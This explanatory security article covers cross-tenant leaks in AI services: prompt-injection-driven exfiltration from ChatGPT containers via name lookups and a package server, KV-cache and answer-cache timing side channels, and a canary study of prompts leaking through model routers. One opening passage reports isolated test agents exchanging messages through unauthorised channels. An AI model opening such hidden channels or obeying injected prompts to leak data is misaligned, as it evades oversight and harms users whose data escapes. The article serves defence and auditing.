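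OpenAI has shut down the package server involved, and the channel was already unavailable when Check Point finished its report. The shutdown closes the path between accounts but doesn't prevent the injection, and an attacker whose injection succeeds can still look for another way out. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated test agents at OpenAI had exchanged messages. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's own assessment of that incident also describes unauthorised channels between separate test environments, and there too the traffic went through a shared internal service.

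### The earlier way out

Six months earlier, Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (2026) had described a path from the same kind of container to the public internet. The container couldn't open outside web pages, but it could still look up a server's address by name, as almost all networked software does. A lookup may pass through several servers before it reaches one that has the answer. Whoever runs that last server sees the name being looked up, which can contain data.

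| | Outbound channel (March) | Cross-account channel (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Service that carried the data | Name lookup | Software packages |
| Where the data ended up | A server outside OpenAI | Another ChatGPT account's container |
| What the attacker needed first | A malicious prompt or a rigged custom GPT | A malicious prompt, shared conversation or rigged custom GPT |
| What OpenAI did | Fixed the fault by February 20 | Shut down the package server |

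A monitor at the edge of OpenAI's network might have caught the first leak but would probably have missed the second, because that data travelled between two containers inside the network. An attacker could also use the outbound path to run commands in the container remotely. The researchers told The Hacker News (2026) that the leak triggered no warning and didn't require the user's confirmation. ChatGPT's safeguards covered the recognised ways for data to leave a conversation, which didn't include name lookups. OpenAI told Check Point that it had already found the underlying problem itself, according to Security Point Break's *ChatGPT Issue Could Have Enabled Silent Data Leakage* (2026).

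Until May 2024, OpenAI gave each user a separate container, but all the custom GPTs that one person used shared it. Embrace The Red's *ChatGPT* reports that each GPT could read and overwrite files the user had given to the others. No file reached another user, but the accounting firm would still have had a problem, because one employee may use one GPT for client A and another for client B.

Containers can also fail to keep tenants apart. TechTarget's *Wiz researchers hacked into leading AI infrastructure providers* (2024) describes how Wiz researchers uploaded malicious models to Hugging Face, Replicate and SAP AI Core, broke out of their containers and reached other customers' models and data. All three companies have fixed the faults. Wiz co-founder Ami Luttwak argued that a container is too weak a barrier between tenants. He may well be right, but a stronger barrier would not have helped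 in the Check Point cases, where the data left through services the containers were meant to use.

### Faster replies to familiar text

Model servers create timing channels when they reuse computation. Before a model writes its first word, it processes the whole prompt. For each token it computes two lists of numbers, a *key* and a *value*, which the attention mechanism uses to process later tokens. These depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts start with the same 5,000 tokens, the server can compute the keys and values for those tokens once, store them in a *key-value cache* and reuse them for the second prompt.

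For a prompt of *n* tokens whose first *h* tokens are already in the cache, the delay before the first word is roughly

*T* = *t*₀ + *c*(*n* − *h*),

where *t*₀ is a fixed delay and *c* is the time per token. If *c* is 0.1 milliseconds, a prompt of 5,000 tokens starts half a second sooner when all of it is in the cache.

If customers share the cache, client B can send a guess and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody recently sent a prompt with the same beginning. The match has to start at the first token, so B can't search for one word in the middle of an unknown letter. A standard form is more exposed because its wording is public. If the form has four blanks with ten likely entries each, there are 10⁴ = 10,000 possible completed forms, but a cache that reveals partial matches lets B work out one blank at a time, with at most 40 guesses.

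Real attacks are harder than this. Network delays make the measurements noisy, and an attacker can't reliably test the same guess twice, because the first attempt puts that guess in the cache.

In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial services for such sharing in late 2024. They sent prompts from one account, sent prompts with the same beginning from another, and compared the second account's reply times with those for new text. Seven providers, including OpenAI, shared a cache between customers on at least one model. Because the researchers wrote the prompts for both accounts, the results show that information could leak between customers, not that anyone had used the leak to spy. At least five providers made changes after learning of the results. In *I Know What You Asked* (2025), Wu and colleagues reconstructed other users'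 prompts piece by piece in a laboratory test of open-source serving software.

OpenAI's documentation now states that organisations don't share prompt caches. That protects the accounting firm from other firms, but A and B both reach the model through the firm's account, so they count as one organisation. If B has a chat page on the firm's website, B can time the replies. In February 2026, Anthropic narrowed the boundary to the workspace, a subdivision of a customer's account, which would let the firm give each client a separate cache. The open-source server vLLM can separate caches if each request carries a secret value for its tenant. The value is optional, and requests without it share a cache, so isolation is default-allow if a developer forgets to include it.

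### What a separate cache costs

Separate caches take memory. An open model such as Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, each with 8 sets of keys and values of 128 numbers, and each number takes 2 bytes. One token therefore needs

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes,

where the first 2 counts the key and the value. Standing instructions of 5,000 tokens fill about 1.6 gigabytes. If the server stores a copy for each of 50 clients, that becomes 82 gigabytes, more than the entire memory of a common 80-gigabyte AI processor. The server also has to process the same instructions 50 times.

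Most of this is unnecessary, since the instructions are the same for everyone and reveal nothing about any client. Labels can determine which sessions may reuse the stored keys and values. The keys and values for a stretch of text depend on everything up to that point, so their label is the join of the labels of all that text. The label contains no client up to the end of the standing instructions, so every session may reuse the keys and values to that point. Once the prompt includes a line from A's letter, the label contains A, and only sessions for A may reuse the keys and values from there on. B can then learn from a fast reply only that somebody recently used the firm's assistant.

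*Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (Chu et al., 2025) describes a system built on a similar principle, which isolates text that looks sensitive and shares the rest. It handled up to 2.66 times as much work as a server with a separate cache for every user. But the system has to detect which text is sensitive, and it will miss some. The accounting firm's runtime already tracks which words came from the standing instructions and which from A's letter, so it doesn't need a detector.

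A server could instead delay fast replies until they take as long as slow ones. This hides the difference and still saves computation, but users no longer get faster answers, which is one of the two main reasons for having a cache.

### Someone else's answer

Some systems cache finished answers as well. To find one that fits, the software turns each question *q* into a list of numbers *e*(*q*) that represents its meaning, and reuses a stored answer if a new question *q*′ is similar enough:

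*e*(*q*) · *e*(*q*′) / (‖*e*(*q*)‖ ‖*e*(*q*′)‖) ≥ θ.

The left side is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction, and θ is the threshold for a match.

Suppose A's director asks "How much tax do we owe this quarter?" and the assistant answers from A's ledger. An hour later, B's director types the same question. The similarity is exactly 1, so the software returns A's figure without calling the model or searching any records. Raising θ doesn't help, because the wording is identical and only the meaning of "we" differs. B gets A's data directly, without timing anything.

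The fix is to include the client and permissions in the match, so that a stored answer is reused only when both are the same. Stored answers also need to expire, or A will get last month's figure after the ledger changes. A shared answer cache damages integrity too, because a user who gets a false answer into it can make the software repeat that answer to everyone who asks something similar. The cache also creates a timing channel. *The Early Bird Catches the Leak* (Song et al., 2024) found that response times can reveal whether another user has recently asked a similar question.

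On March 20, 2023, some ChatGPT users saw the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI traced this to a bug in the software connecting its servers to a cache of user information. The servers reused a pool of open connections. If a server cancelled a request at the wrong moment, the reply stayed in the connection, and the next person's request could receive it. A change that morning had made cancellations much more frequent. The bug may also have exposed payment details, though not full card numbers, of 1.2% of the ChatGPT Plus subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window.

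The hotel researchers had the same concern about reused database connections. OpenAI's fix included a check that data from the cache belongs to the user who requested it. That check could also catch leaks caused by bugs in the connection software that no one has found yet.

### Two million marked prompts

The accounting firm can inspect its own caches but not the machines that run the model, and it may not know who owns those machines. Many companies buy access through a *router*, a service that forwards each request to one of several providers, and that provider may be reselling another company's capacity. The firm's list shows this whole route as a single entry, "assistant to model", but every company along it can read the prompt.

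*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) measured where such prompts go. From July to November 2026, HD Moore, who leads research at the industrial security company Dragos, and his team sent about two million test prompts containing *canaries*, planted secrets that no legitimate system would use. According to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*, each prompt held a one-time web link, a fake login and a working key to an empty Amazon Web Services account. Each secret went out in only one request to one provider, so if somebody used it, the team knew which prompt had leaked and which route it had taken.

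To find out which company on a route was responsible, Moore sent identical requests for the same model through different resellers and watched which secrets were later used. The team also reconstructed about 2,000 routes from error messages and image downloads. Hundreds of them included a system it couldn't identify.

The worst leaks came from break-ins at three or more hosting providers. In the largest, attackers took about 200 AWS keys in late October and tested some within hours. They searched the empty accounts for stored secrets and tried to create new accounts to keep access. Some of the stolen prompts came from requests that a provider had rejected before any model ran. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, Moore infers from this that the attackers copied requests as they arrived at the provider, so separating customers inside the model servers would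 not have protected them. None of the three providers had noticed the break-ins.

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that resellers on one marketplace could read and store customers' prompts with ordinary logging tools. Privacy settings didn't reliably help either because, in Moore's words, "a privacy flag only binds the first hop". Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory opened the planted links from more than half of the requests sent to its models between July and October, and from about two-thirds of those marked "no data collection" or "Zero Data Retention". They also opened links from requests sent to some American hosts that resold the laboratory's models.

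Lampson's weaker rule would have required each company on the route to be trustworthy or to accept the same restriction as the company before it. A setting in the customer's account can't satisfy that rule unless every company passes the setting on and obeys it.

A used secret is strong evidence that the prompt reached somebody else, because the secret existed nowhere else. An opened link is weaker evidence of storage, since an automated system may open links while it processes a request. But Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* describes a link that somebody in China opened 24 days after the request and that several devices then visited, which such processing can't explain. The study can't show how common leaks are across the industry. Someone who copies a prompt but never uses the secret or opens the link leaves no trace, so the true number of leaks could be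 higher, and the routes Moore tested may not be the ones most companies use. Dragos hasn't named the three providers, so outsiders can't check those findings.

Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* reports that OpenRouter, a large router, responded to the results by removing three providers and withdrawing the no-retention label from 125 endpoints, the addresses that accept requests. Some endpoints lost the label only as a precaution, and all of them must pass a check to get it back. OpenRouter says nobody breached its own systems, and it is adopting Moore's method to see where providers forward requests.

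### Finding the flows that nobody listed

An inventory of shared services should be based on observing what sessions do, because design documents often leave out side effects. A diagram of ChatGPT's containers might have shown package downloads but not the notes attached to packages. The accounting firm can record every connection a session makes during a normal week, then work out for each service what one client's session can change and who can notice the change.

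| Shared service | What A's session can change | Who could notice | How to close the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package server | Data attached to packages | B's session | Give sessions read-only access |
| Name lookup | The names it asks for | Whoever runs an outside server | Answer only names on a fixed list |
| Key-value cache | Which text is in the cache | B, from reply times | Share only the standing instructions |
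| Answer cache | Stored answers | B, when asking a similar question | Match on the client as well as the question |
| Pooled connections | Replies left behind | The next session to use the connection | Check whose data came back |
| Model router | The prompt itself | Every company on the route | Name the permitted providers |

The firm can then test for storage channels with two invented clients. A session for the first writes a unique marker everywhere it can, and a session for the second looks for it. Then the two clients swap roles. If all clients' sessions come from one template, this pair can stand in for the 2,450 ordered pairs among 50 real clients. A client with special exceptions needs a separate test.

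Detecting a timing channel takes many more measurements. Suppose a cached prompt saves 50 milliseconds, but reply times vary for other reasons with a standard deviation of 200 milliseconds. With *m* cached and *m* uncached prompts, the uncertainty in the difference between the two averages is about 200 × √(2/*m*) milliseconds. At *m* = 100, the uncertainty is 28 milliseconds, too large to distinguish a 50-millisecond effect from chance with much confidence. At *m* = 1,000, it falls to 9 milliseconds, and the leak is obvious. An engineer who stops at 100 could report that the cache is private when it isn't. Each measurement also needs fresh text, because the test's earlier prompts may already be cached.

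To check the route requests take beyond the firm's own systems, Moore recommends planting canaries and testing whether a privacy setting changes where requests go. The firm should use a different canary for each provider and treat any use of one as a security incident. It can also have software remove passwords and keys from prompts before they leave, though such a filter would miss a secret like A's turnover. Running the model on its own machines would remove the outside companies from the route, but many small firms can't afford that. Buying directly from a major provider costs less and at least leaves only one contract to read.

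Some links in the Dragos study were opened months after a single request, so the firm has to watch its canaries for at least that long. It also has to plant new ones whenever a provider or route changes.
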